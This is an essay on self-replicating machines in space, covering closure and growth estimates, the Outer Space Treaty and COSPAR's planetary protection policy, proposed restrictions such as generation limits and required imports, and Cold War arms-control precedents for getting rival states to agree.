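# Binding restraint on self-replicating machines in space: what planetary protection and the space treaties show

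## What self-replicating space systems are and what law applies to them

A self-replicating space system is a machine, or a group of machines, that lands on the Moon, an asteroid or some other body and builds working copies of itself from material it finds there. The copies can then do the same. Launching mass from Earth is expensive, and a small first shipment that grew on its own could become a mine, a power station or a fleet of probes with few or no further launches. The same ability is a problem for other states, because once growth no longer depends on supplies from Earth, a single launch by one government or company could commit large parts of the solar system to a use nobody else agreed to, and the sender might be unable to stop it. Nobody has launched such a system. Whether governments could restrict launches beforehand, and ensure that the restriction was obeyed, depends first on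 what these machines are, how fast they could spread and what the law already covers.

A *replicator* is a machine or organism that can make working copies of itself, which can then copy themselves. Bacteria are replicators. A fully automatic factory that only makes satellites is not, and neither is a robot that builds a duplicate unable to copy itself. A *von Neumann probe* is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material found where it arrives and sends them on. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-replicators since the 1960s, the physicist Frank Tipler used the name in 1980 while arguing that intelligent aliens do not exist, because if they did, their probes ought to be here.

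### From von Neumann's constructor to a lunar factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out the logical organisation a self-copying machine would need. As NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) recounts, he pictured a machine with an arm and a memory tape, floating among spare parts. The tape directs the arm to pick up parts, check them, throw back the wrong ones and join the right ones in order. When the second machine's body is complete, the first copies its own tape onto the second's blank tape and switches the new machine on. Copying the tape answers an old objection that a self-copying machine would need a full description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on for ever. The tape does not have to describe itself, because the machine follows it once as instructions and then duplicates it.

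A *universal constructor* is a machine that can build anything that can be made from the available kinds of parts, given a tape with the right instructions. It can reproduce because it is made from those same kinds of parts. Von Neumann proved that such a constructor can exist in a simplified world, a grid of cells each in one of 29 states. The proof assumes the parts are already available, so it leaves out what is hard for an engineer, which is making them.

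A NASA summer study addressed that gap in 1980. Over about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara, a team under Richard Laing designed a factory that would use lunar soil as its raw material. The system would grow from a *seed*, the first equipment launched, weighing 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could land. Robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt paving slabs, then unfold a round plant 120 metres across on top of them, under a roof of solar cells. Other robots would strip-mine a ring around the plant. Inside, one section would extract elements from the soil with acid, another would cast parts and trim them with lasers, and a third would assemble the parts into more plant equipment.

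NASA's team chose a replication time of one working year as a trial value, without deriving it. They then added up the masses of the subsystems that a plant would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, and got a total between 63 and 146 tonnes. The assumed seed mass falls inside that range, so the design is at least self-consistent. The team called the component figures crude estimates, and the estimate for the chemical section alone ranged from 15 to 76 tonnes. NASA did not take the project further.

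### Closure

Such a plant's *closure* is the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make without supplies from Earth. Later writers tend to credit the 1980 study with a figure of 90 to 96 per cent. The figure is in the study, but NASA's team took it from earlier work on space factories that did not replicate. The team called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", meaning microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments and other light items that are hard to make.

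The team's own calculation concerned chemical elements. For each element, they divided its share of the finished factory by its share of the lunar soil, allowing for a 7 per cent loss in extraction, to find how many kilograms of soil the plant must process per kilogram of factory. An element that makes up 1 per cent of the factory and 0.1 per cent of the soil requires about 11 kilograms, and the element that requires the most soil determines the total. Full closure took 45 kilograms of soil for a factory that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84-element make-up of United States industry. Exceeding 90 per cent closure took only 2 to 14 kilograms in every case, which is why Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a shorter account of the same factory, thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest. The calculation tests whether the soil contains enough of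 each element, but leaves open the much harder question of whether a plant could turn lunar silicon into a working processor.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, examined how much of itself a small craft could copy with current or near-term technology. Their probe weighs under 100 kilograms. It collects metal powder from an asteroid, mixes it with an organic binder to make a kind of metal clay, prints parts from the clay, and assembles them with the same arm that collected the powder. The digging and printing equipment and some of the propulsion system, 47 kilograms in total, count as made on site. Another 23 kilograms come from Earth, including the computers, sensors, radios and rolls of solar cells. Borgue and Hein therefore put closure, the share of the probe's mass made on site, at roughly 70 per cent. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the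 47 kilograms include whole modules whose wiring and electrical parts would also come from Earth.

Copying ends when the carried parts run out. A probe that set off with electronics for ten copies would carry an extra 230 kilograms and could give rise to ten more probes in total, over however many generations. Any system short of full closure is likewise limited by its supply of imported parts. At 70 per cent closure, each tonne of parts from Earth supports about 3.3 tonnes of new machinery; at 96 per cent, it supports 25. Growth can continue for as long as shipments keep pace, so whoever controls the shipments can stop it, unless the system reaches full closure and no longer needs them.

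### Growth and doubling time

The *doubling time* is the time a replicating population or industry takes to double in number or mass. If it stays constant, the growth law is

mass = seed × 2^(time / doubling time)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles its mass every year reaches about 105 million tonnes after 20 years (100 × 2^20). If each doubling takes five years, the seed doubles only four times in that time and reaches 1,600 tonnes.

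| Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 102,400 tonnes | 105 million tonnes | 107 billion tonnes |
| 2 years | 3,200 tonnes | 102,400 tonnes | 3.3 million tonnes |
| 5 years | 400 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes | 6,400 tonnes |

An ordinary factory adds the same amount each year, so it falls far behind one that replicates. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite a working group's example in which a 100-tonne lunar plant that could not replicate would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. The size of the seed matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with 12 tonnes instead of 100 sets a replicating system back by about three doublings, which is three years at the fastest rate in the table.

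NASA's projection was well below 105 million tonnes. The team allowed a year for setting up, and their growth table counts each working year as two calendar years. After 20 calendar years, the table shows 512 seed-sized units, or 51,200 tonnes, which is about 1/2,000 of what yearly doubling would give. A second column, in which the machines pool their work on each new copy, shows 12,367 units at the same date.

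Constant doubling cannot last in any case. A single seed unit would need fewer than 32 doublings to reach about three billion units, enough to cover the whole Moon. Between the stars, travel speed limits growth, because a population inside an expanding sphere can grow no faster than the cube of time, however quickly its members reproduce. The team found no such limit within the solar system, where machines replicating yearly across a planet's surface would need to spread outward at a few metres an hour at most.

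### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw material. NASA's team proposed four stages of development that still serve as a measure. In the first, a robot assembles a duplicate from supplied parts, and the duplicate must be able to do the same. In the second, the robot also builds other useful things. In the third, it starts from metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, from soil and ore. Working hardware is at the first stage. Borgue and Hein found only systems that join prefabricated parts, and *More Recent Developments* describes such systems as slow and dependent on specialised surroundings. Both surveys date from about 2020. Borgue and Hein also named immature AI as a main constraint on their design, though it is much less of a constraint now. The other constraints they named, which concern printing and mining in near-weightlessness,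 depend less on software.

Plans are far more ambitious. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, proposed landing as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years. Operators on Earth would run the equipment at first, and the system would move from low closure towards full closure. In their model, the system grows by the end of that period to between 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots and 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots.

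Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car company Tesla, now talks in similar terms. In February 2026 he predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (The News International, 2026) reports that when asked in June about building such a probe, he said a legion of Optimus robots with solar panels would be the first. On 4 August he told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, "faster than you think". *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) adds that the factories would make the company's planned Starmind AI satellites and eventually launch them with an electromagnetic accelerator, and that Musk gave no details about the robots. In November, according to *Elon Musk wants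 to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026), SpaceX was also set to compete for NASA's $10 billion in contracts for a lunar base.

These are still intentions, and Kovac notes in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that Musk's timelines do not always hold. Starship, the rocket the plan depends on, was still making test flights in August. But Patrick Suermann of Texas A&M University, an outside engineer whom Kovac interviewed, thought lunar manufacturing was a reasonable idea and pointed to NASA's schedule for a permanent base by 2032.

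A lunar satellite factory would not have to be a replicator either. It would become one to the extent that its robots made more robots and factories out of lunar material. Musk did not mention closure in his remark about the first von Neumann probe. A humanoid robot could do the manual work, but the system would also need a smelter and a plant to make the robot's chips. Full closure would matter even with the launch capacity he promises for Starship, which is more than a million tons to orbit a year and probably ten million eventually. At 96 per cent closure, the 105 million tonnes in the table would include 4.2 million tonnes of parts from Earth, half of them needed in the twentieth year. After three more years of doubling, the yearly need would exceed ten million tonnes.

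The most specific technical doubts come from a metallurgist. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, published in July, raises four:

- Concentrating useful elements out of raw soil relies, on Earth, on gravity, water and air, which asteroids lack.
- Smelting needs heat-resistant furnace linings, which themselves have to come out of a furnace.
- The last few per cent of closure consists of the hardest items, semiconductors above all.
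- Machines would decay on voyages of tens of thousands of years.

The first and last of these apply more to asteroid miners and starships than to a lunar factory, which would have a sixth of Earth's gravity and be only days away. For furnace linings, NASA's diagrams do include a kiln for heat-resistant materials, but Marinko complains that no study he knows of has worked through the loop as an actual process, accounting for every input and waste stream. He makes a similar point about wire insulation, which on Earth is nearly always plastic. The 1980 design specified aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt, but Marinko says mineral insulation of that sort is brittle, heavy and hard to apply to fine wire. Some readers replied that carbon-rich asteroids hold plenty of organic material. One reader agreed about furnace linings but expected a solution within a decade or two of serious work, and called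 chip-making by far the biggest hurdle.

NASA's vitamin parts, Borgue and Hein's 23 kilograms and Marinko's third objection all involve semiconductors. If semiconductors remain an obstacle, the first systems to fly will be partial replicators that depend on Earth for their electronics. No one knows how long the obstacle will last, so a rule written today would have to allow for the possibility that it disappears.

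### The Outer Space Treaty and COSPAR

Freitas and Merkle urged in 2004 that the law prohibit artificial replicators that are not inherently safe, but no treaty does so. Self-replicating systems in space instead fall under general space law, chiefly the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the treaty during the Cold War, and more than 110 states, including China, have since joined it. None of its articles mentions replicators, but five are relevant to them.

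Article I leaves all states free to explore and use outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, without discrimination and with access to every area of those bodies. They must do so for the benefit and in the interests of all countries. A state that wanted to land a self-replicating factory would cite this article first, since building one is a use of space. A state that objected might cite it too, because machines that spread across a region would in practice shut others out. The article sets no threshold for excessive use.

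Article II bars nations from appropriating space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A government therefore could not gain title to the Moon by covering it with machines. It could still possess the Moon without claiming title, and the treaty has no procedure for deciding when possession amounts to appropriation. The United States and several other governments also hold that a company may own the material it extracts, and a replicator would consume such material.

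Article IV bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also requires them to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. A factory that copies itself is not a weapon merely because it could make one. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", so its text offers little support for arguing that an uncontrolled replicator is one.

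Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires the appropriate state to provide *authorization and continuing supervision* of companies. SpaceX, for example, needs permission from the United States government, which is responsible to other states for what the company does. This is the most useful of the five articles for replicators. Continuing supervision would be demanding, though, because it would have to cover machines built after the state granted the licence.

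Article IX requires states to act with due regard for the interests of other states and to avoid the "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, as well as harm to the Earth's environment from material brought back. A state with reason to believe that a planned activity could harmfully interfere with the peaceful activities of other states must consult them before it goes ahead, but they cannot veto it. The treaty does not define contamination. States have applied the term mainly to microbes and organic material, so a spreading population of machines would be a new case.

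COSPAR, the Committee on Space Research, was founded in 1958, and its members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions. It writes the policy on *planetary protection*, the rules meant to keep spacecraft from carrying life between Earth and other worlds. For some missions, these rules include numerical limits on microbes. COSPAR cannot compel anyone to follow the policy, but it has effect because space agencies adopt it and governments treat it as a way of meeting Article IX. Because microbes are replicators, the policy is the nearest thing to a working rule against sending replicators to other worlds.

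### What "binding" and "credible" mean

From here on, a restriction on launches is *binding* if it places a legal duty on states and, through them, on their companies. Article VI is binding, but COSPAR's policy becomes binding only when a government writes it into a licence or a law. A restriction is *credible* if somebody would probably detect a breach and respond in time. A rule can be binding without being credible, as with a treaty that nobody can check. A voluntary limit may still be credible if every launch is easy to inspect and the other parties would retaliate against a breach.

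NASA's team considered controlling the technology on Earth by selling factories with the ability to replicate removed, but they foresaw a black market in kits to restore it and doubted that anyone could keep the technology "in check for long". In space, much depends on responding while the machines are still few enough to disable, which depends on how fast they multiply. Suppose that detecting a forbidden 100-tonne seed, agreeing what to do and reaching it take five years. If the system doubles every five years, the responders face 200 tonnes of machinery. If it doubles every year, they face 3,200 tonnes, or 6,400 if they arrive a year late.

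## Choosing what the rule forbids

Governments can respond only once they agree that a launch has broken the rule, so the rule has to forbid something they can recognise. What it should forbid depends on which danger worries them most. People who have thought about self-replicating probes disagree about which danger is most worrying, and some oppose a ban altogether.

### A dispute about aliens

Tipler assumed that any technological species would eventually build a self-replicating constructor with roughly human intelligence, which experts of his day expected within a century. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes his calculation that such a machine, using present-day rockets, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so the probes should have arrived long ago. Nobody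 has found one, and Tipler concluded that the species that would have sent them do not exist. He did not think cost would stop a species from sending probes, since it would pay only for the first one. In a 1982 exchange of letters, Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, he put the price of a 1,000-ton probe at $3 billion to $30 billion. The astronomer Frank Drake objected in the same exchange that Tipler had mistaken what was possible for what was inevitable.

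Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build such probes. They calculated that exponential growth would turn the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of a single probe within 2 million years, and argued that any species clever enough to build the probe would foresee this, according to the summary in *Cosmological thinking* (2010). The figure cannot apply to Tipler's probes, which would travel at about 30 kilometres a second and so get only some 200 light years from home in that time, in a Galaxy 100,000 light years across. Sagan and Newman also assumed a much faster rate of copying than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight. Inside the solar system, though, distance hardly slows replication, so the worry still applies there.

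They feared a copying error. Wiley (2011) explains in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that a mutated probe might attack its makers or, like a cancer, escape the limits on its reproduction. Tipler had already conceded the risk and suggested designing the machine so that a miscopied offspring would not work at all. Wiley thinks this might need only a simple checksum, a number calculated from the instructions that no longer matches if they change. He also notes that filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star, whereas a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a single cancer. He infers that even probes no more reliable than cells would together carry a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk.

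That comparison makes the probes look safer than they would be, because a tumour dies with its host and a runaway probe has no host to limit it. Error correction also wouldn't stop a designer who wants unlimited copying. Wiley sets deliberate release aside because neither camp in the debate had it in mind, but governments writing a rule would have to consider it.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, took a middle position in the Physics Today letters. He doubted that any template could guarantee faithful copies, because cosmic rays would alter the machines in transit. But if a careful society did launch such machines, he expected it to keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (roughly a thousand light years). His letter is an early proposal for limiting range instead of replication.

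Sagan and Newman's appeal to caution can explain the absence of probes only if practically every civilisation is cautious, and a treaty would have the same weakness. Wiley shows that partial restraint would achieve little. If 100,000 societies have ever arisen, only one in ten sends probes, and each mission reaches a hundredth of the Galaxy, there would still be about 100 probes in the solar system today. The absence of probes is therefore poor evidence that restraint works, since there may have been nobody to send them.

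A newer argument for a rule applies the same reasoning to humanity's own future. If people settle a million star systems, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing a replicator built to destroy the rest, the chance of at least one release is about 63 per cent in the first century and over 99 per cent within five. Messages between stars take years, so nobody could supervise the settlements from a distance. On this view, the rule has to be in place before the first departure, while there are few actors.

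The conclusion depends on the risks being independent and on attack beating defence, so that one release is enough. Nobody knows whether either condition holds. The first launch also may not be the point of no return, since faster ships launched decades later could overtake the first ship.

### The case against a ban

Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, is developing a self-replicating machine for the Moon and thinks it is unrealistic to abstain from using such machines. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, lists reasons to send them to the stars, including scouting ahead of migration, the advantage of being first and insurance against a disaster on Earth. The only reason he sees not to send them is indifference to the growth of knowledge. This leaves out the danger Sagan and Newman described, which Ellery believes engineers can remove. His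 list is still a fair account of what a complete ban would give up, though a ban would also rule out cheap industry on the Moon. However, the advantage of being first benefits only whoever gets it, which gives everyone else a reason to want a rule.

The other objection is to enforcement. To guarantee that nobody ever launches a replicator, some authority would have to know every way of building one, watch everyone who might try, and be strong enough to stop them. An authority with those powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove, and a mistaken ban would then last as long as the tyranny did.

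The philosopher William MacAskill takes concentrated power just as seriously, but he sees it as a danger of having no rule. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make it permanent by seizing unowned resources in space. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow every rival without fighting them. MacAskill stresses that his proposals are early ideas and that many may be misguided. Still, the risk of tyranny is not a decisive objection to a rule, because a free-for-all could also lead to tyranny.

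A rule can also restrict replication without prohibiting it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) takes up Sagan and Newman's warning and predicts that an advanced AI would treat uncontrolled replication as a major risk. The paper predicts that the AI would still expand, but through slow, controlled and auditable copying. Most proposed rules aim at something similar.

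### The Foresight guidelines

Nanotechnologists had to make the same choice in the 1990s. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined microscopic replicators that escape and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He called this "gray goo", a phrase he came to regret, according to Universe Today. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler helped to found, drafted safety guidelines at a workshop in 1999 and later revised them.

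Under the guidelines, researchers could still work on replication, but no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggested several ways to ensure this. A device could depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or it could need a broadcast signal to copy itself. Its blueprint could also be encrypted so that any copying error would scramble it. Compliance was voluntary, and the guidelines remain untested in practice because nobody has built a device of the kind Drexler imagined.

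The central principle would forbid too much in space, because the Moon is a natural, uncontrolled environment and a lunar replicator is meant to copy itself there. The idea of an artificial vitamin works better, since a machine on the Moon can depend on something that only Earth supplies.

### Rules about replication itself

The simplest rule would ban full replication, meaning any system that can make complete working copies of itself from local material. It would place almost no burden on industry today, because no such system exists. But it would not limit the growth of systems that fall short of full replication, and an operator could add the last missing piece after launch.

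The rule would have to cover groups of machines as well as single ones. If a robot builds smelters and a smelter builds robots, neither machine copies itself, but the pair does. States exploit such gaps, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit when it designed one to come down before completing a full orbit.

A second possibility is to allow replication but limit the number of generations. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on the ends of human DNA strands. They shorten each time a cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine would store its instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of tiny magnetised rings that withstands radiation well. Attached to the array is a tail of blank cells, one for each permitted generation. Reproduction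 then takes four steps:

1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring it may build in this generation, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. It copies its instructions into the blank memory.

The parent has to shorten its own tail because, unlike a dividing cell, it survives. Otherwise it could go on producing offspring with full-length tails. Ellery prefers removing a physical cell to lowering a number in software, because it is more robust. If every machine survives, the population is

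population = (1 + offspring per generation)^(number of generations)

With two offspring per generation and a tail of 13 blank memory cells, the population grows to 3^13, or about 1.6 million machines. With a tail of 24 cells, it grows to about 282 billion, more than one for each of the Galaxy's 100 billion or so stars. Ellery gives 424 billion, but that figure adds the totals for successive generations and so counts surviving machines repeatedly. The difference between a population suited to the Moon and one that could fill the Galaxy is therefore eleven cells, so somebody would have to count the cells before launch.

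The second counter is the weak point. The design needs it only with two offspring per generation, but with one, reaching 1.5 million machines takes 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. Ellery warns that a fault in this counter could lead to uncontrolled replication, much as cancer follows when cells wrongly switch on the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. As a backstop, he proposes storing a computer virus in the machine's memory that would cripple its computing system if it started on a third offspring. A more basic difficulty is that a machine that can build memory arrays can build a longer tail, so the limit lasts only while its instructions stay unchanged. Error-correcting codes protect the instructions from accidental changes, but they don't prevent the machine's owner from changing them.

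An honest operator would lose little under this rule. Thirteen generations are enough for a large industry, and an operator who used them up could apply to send another seed.

The third possibility is to cap closure, which would keep every system dependent on shipments from Earth. This would be expensive for industry, because high closure makes the system worth building. Under a 90 per cent cap, an operator who could have reached 96 per cent would have to import two and a half times as much.

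The share of a machine's mass that comes from Earth is a poor guide to how much the machine depends on Earth. The lunar replicator described by Ellery and Eiben in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* would need no chips, because its electronics would use vacuum tubes made from lunar material. But it would need salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon and without them it could not make the magnets for its motors, among much else. Ellery and Eiben treat this salt as a kill switch. They add a second switch on the Moon, a central store of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.

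A rule could follow Ellery and Eiben's example and require every system to depend on a named import, such as salt, that it cannot make or replace. It would also have to limit stockpiles, since an operator with ten years' supply could ignore an embargo for ten years. The import would differ from place to place, and Ellery and Eiben note that salt would not work on Mars. They also expect central supply depots to become bottlenecks as the population grows. Their strictest option is to let only a central factory build replicators, but that gives up exponential growth.

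### Rules about scale, distance and timing

Other rules avoid defining replication. MacAskill suggests in his essay for Forethought that states could ban the use of certain types or quantities of space resources, or regulate how many objects anyone sends into orbit. A cap on the quantity of machinery or mined material would apply however the machines were made, so it would cover robots and smelters alike. It would also restrict ordinary mines that replicate nothing. If each company had its own cap, companies might split into subsidiaries to multiply their allowances. A single cap on everyone's total would prevent this, but states would have to divide it.

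Fast growth leaves little time to enforce such a cap. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would pass 10,000 tonnes in its seventh year and double with each year of delay after that. The cap would have to be low enough to allow for the delay, which would restrict slow and harmless projects more tightly.

MacAskill's clause on leaving the solar system is narrower. New space laws and treaties could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to resources there, or could allow such travel only when others had verified that its purpose was scientific. He expects little resistance to the clause, which is plausible because no company now earns money from other stars. The clause directly addresses the danger Sagan and Newman raised but does nothing about a scramble for the Moon or the asteroids. The scientific exception would need careful drafting, since a self-replicating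 probe is both a scientific instrument and a means of settlement.

Some of the restrictions in Forethought's essay would take effect only after a trigger, such as an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement) or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Such a rule would restrict nobody until then, so governments and companies might accept it while they still think the trigger is remote. They would need to agree in advance on who declares that an intelligence explosion has begun, and on whether the "space economy" includes services such as satellite television, which companies sell on Earth. If the space economy started at 1 per cent and doubled every year, it would overtake a static Earth economy in under seven years. By the time the restriction took effect, the companies it restrained would be richer and better able to resist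 it.

MacAskill also wants major new laws to lapse unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years, because advanced AI could make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, which helped bring in other countries alongside the United States, and moved to definitive agreements about nine years later. An expiry date would partly answer the objection from tyranny. But even a brief lapse would be especially risky for replicators, because a launch during that time could be impossible to undo. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force until states had agreed on its replacement.

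### Three test cases

Suppose first that a lunar factory makes everything except its chips, and that chips are 1 per cent of its mass. A ban on full replication would allow it. A 90 per cent closure cap would forbid it, which would be a serious loss, since this is the kind of factory that a lunar industry would most want. A rule requiring a named import would allow it, with chips as the import. But chips are so light that 100 tonnes of them would support 10,000 tonnes of machinery, so a few early shipments could free the factory from outside control for years. The limit on stockpiles would therefore matter more than the limit on closure.

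The next case is a capsule of microbes. *Directed panspermia* means deliberately seeding other worlds with life. The biologists Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973, and Ellery mentions it as a possible job for self-replicating probes. Microbes are already full replicators wherever they find what they need to grow, and they require no engineering breakthrough. A rule limited to machines would not cover them. A generation limit would rule them out outright, because bacteria have circular DNA without telomeres and, as Ellery points out, can multiply indefinitely. Quantity caps would not help, because a capsule weighing a few kilograms would pass any of them. The clause on leaving the solar system would cover a capsule bound for another star but not one bound for Mars.

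If a ban included the words "or organism" and were taken literally, it would end human spaceflight, because every astronaut carries bacteria. It would have to cover only organisms that somebody releases to grow outside a sealed habitat, and inspectors would then have to judge purpose and containment as well as biology. Legitimate industry would lose almost nothing, and the burden would fall on people who think that spreading life is good in itself.

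The hardest case is a general-purpose robot that leaves Earth to do ordinary work. A year later, its owner transmits instructions that enable it to build more robots with the mining and printing equipment already on site. No new machine has left Earth, so a rule about launches would not cover the change. The robot also has no tail of memory cells that a rule could forbid. A cap on the number of robots would take effect only after the population had grown.

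Ellery counts updates of this kind as an advantage, writing in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that replicators need never become obsolete because their owners can broadcast new designs to them. He also proposes read-only control systems in that paper to prevent unwanted behaviour. The two proposals are compatible only if the part that governs copying is fixed and the rest can be updated. Ellery and Eiben would go further and stop the machines from learning or from transmitting to one another, though they admit that the circuits need some adjustment for variations in manufacture. Frozen software would be a serious drawback for the robotics industry, since it would rule out repairing faults as well as adding abilities. Dependence on imported chips is a more reliable restraint, because a software update cannot give the machines a chip plant.

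| Rule | Factory importing only chips | Capsule of microbes | Robot updated after launch | Cost to legitimate industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on full replication | Not covered | Covered if the rule includes organisms | Covered only if the rule applies after launch and the site needs no imports | Almost none today |
| Generation limit | Allowed with a counter | Forbidden if the rule includes organisms | Missed unless the rule covers updates | Low |
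| 90% closure cap | Forbidden | Forbidden if the rule includes organisms | Covered if somebody measures the whole site | High |
| Required import with a stockpile limit | Allowed, under control | Forbidden if the rule includes organisms | Controlled while it needs chips | Moderate |
| Quantity cap | Covered once large | Covered too late | Covered once large | Falls on ordinary mines too |
| Consent to leave the solar system | Not covered | Covered only if bound for another star | Not covered unless it or its products leave | Almost none today |
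| Threshold trigger | Covered after the threshold | Missed if sent earlier | Covered after the threshold | None at first, possibly high later |

No single rule handles all three cases well. The most promising combination would require a named import from Earth, limit stockpiles of it, and separately forbid releasing organisms to grow on other worlds. States might as well add the clause on leaving the solar system, since it would burden them very little. The robot case shows that the duty has to depend on what a system can do at any given time, so an operator would need new permission for an update that enabled copying, just as for a launch. That is much more intrusive than a ban on certain launches, and rival states would have to accept it for their own companies.

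## Getting rival states to agree

Between 1963 and 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop exploding nuclear weapons in space, to keep them out of orbit and to make no territorial claims on the Moon, with very little provision for inspection. Neither ever signed the 1979 United Nations agreement on sharing the Moon's resources. They accepted the earlier commitments and not the later one largely because of what each government thought it was giving up.

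### Nuclear tests in space

The United States first exploded nuclear weapons in space in 1958, in secret, to find out whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons they released and so disable incoming missiles. By the end of 1962, it had carried out five tests in space and the Soviet Union four, according to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy. The largest test, Starfish Prime, took place about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. It put out streetlamps in Hawaii and added a layer of radiation around the planet that damaged at least six satellites, including a Soviet one and Britain's first.

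Further tests were worth less to Washington after Starfish because the explosion had given military planners much of what they wanted to know about the effect on satellites. More tests would also endanger President Kennedy's Moon programme. Less than a month after Starfish, he asked officials whether further tests might "make a lunar journey prohibitive" and told them to look for tests they could drop. Moscow condemned Starfish loudly, but it wanted similar data for its own missile defences and held two more tests over Kazakhstan that October, one of which started a fire that burned down a power plant.

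Governments had been discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests since 1955, and inspection was the main obstacle. Other states could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from a distance, but they could mistake an underground one for an earthquake. In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven automatic seismic stations and seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three stations and two or three inspections, according to the official history of ACDA, the American arms control agency.

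The negotiators therefore left underground tests out and agreed on the rest in ten days. Each side could check the other's compliance by *national technical means*, its own satellites, radars and other sensors. Both could keep developing warheads through underground tests, so they mainly gave up learning more about how nuclear explosions in space affect missiles and satellites.

### Copper needles and the duty to consult

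Project West Ford caused a similar quarrel, though it involved no bomb. The American military wanted a long-distance radio link that an enemy could not cut. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to put about 480 million copper needles, each under two centimetres long, into a ring some 3,500 kilometres up and bounce signals off them. Radio astronomers feared the ring would spoil their observations, and the International Astronomical Union protested in 1961. The needles failed to disperse after the first launch that October, but a second launch in May 1963 worked. Sunlight pushed most of the needles back into the atmosphere within a few years, and the harm to astronomy was slight.

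The critics also objected to one government deciding alone. After Starfish, Buono reports, more than 700 British scientists asked governments to discuss future space experiments, nuclear or not, with the researchers they might affect. Soviet diplomats wanted to require agreement, and in June 1962 they proposed that a state get the consent of the countries concerned before taking measures that might hinder others' peaceful use of space. A 1958 Soviet draft resolution had gone further, according to UNIDIR's *Prevention of an Arms Race in Outer Space* (1991). Under it, states would launch rockets into space only as part of an agreed international programme.

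States adopted neither idea. The General Assembly's Declaration of Legal Principles, adopted in December 1963, required only consultation, and Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty repeats that duty. The United States became less free to surprise other countries, but it could still launch. A ban on replicator launches would require the kind of control that states rejected then.

### Weapons in orbit

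American officials disagreed about the value of nuclear weapons in orbit. Air Force generals wanted them, and the strategist Thomas Schelling thought they might strengthen deterrence by making a surprise attack riskier. Eisenhower's advisers had concluded in 1955 that satellites would always be a poor way to deliver bombs, and most scientists in government still agreed. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. A later paper from the NRO, the agency that ran American spy satellites, quotes his reasoning that nothing would do more to stimulate a Soviet programme than an American one.

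The Soviet Union seems to have valued the option more. In 1961 it began work on its partial-orbit missile, which could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. American intelligence expected the missile to have little military value in the near term but some propaganda value. A ban on stationing weapons in orbit would hardly restrict this project.

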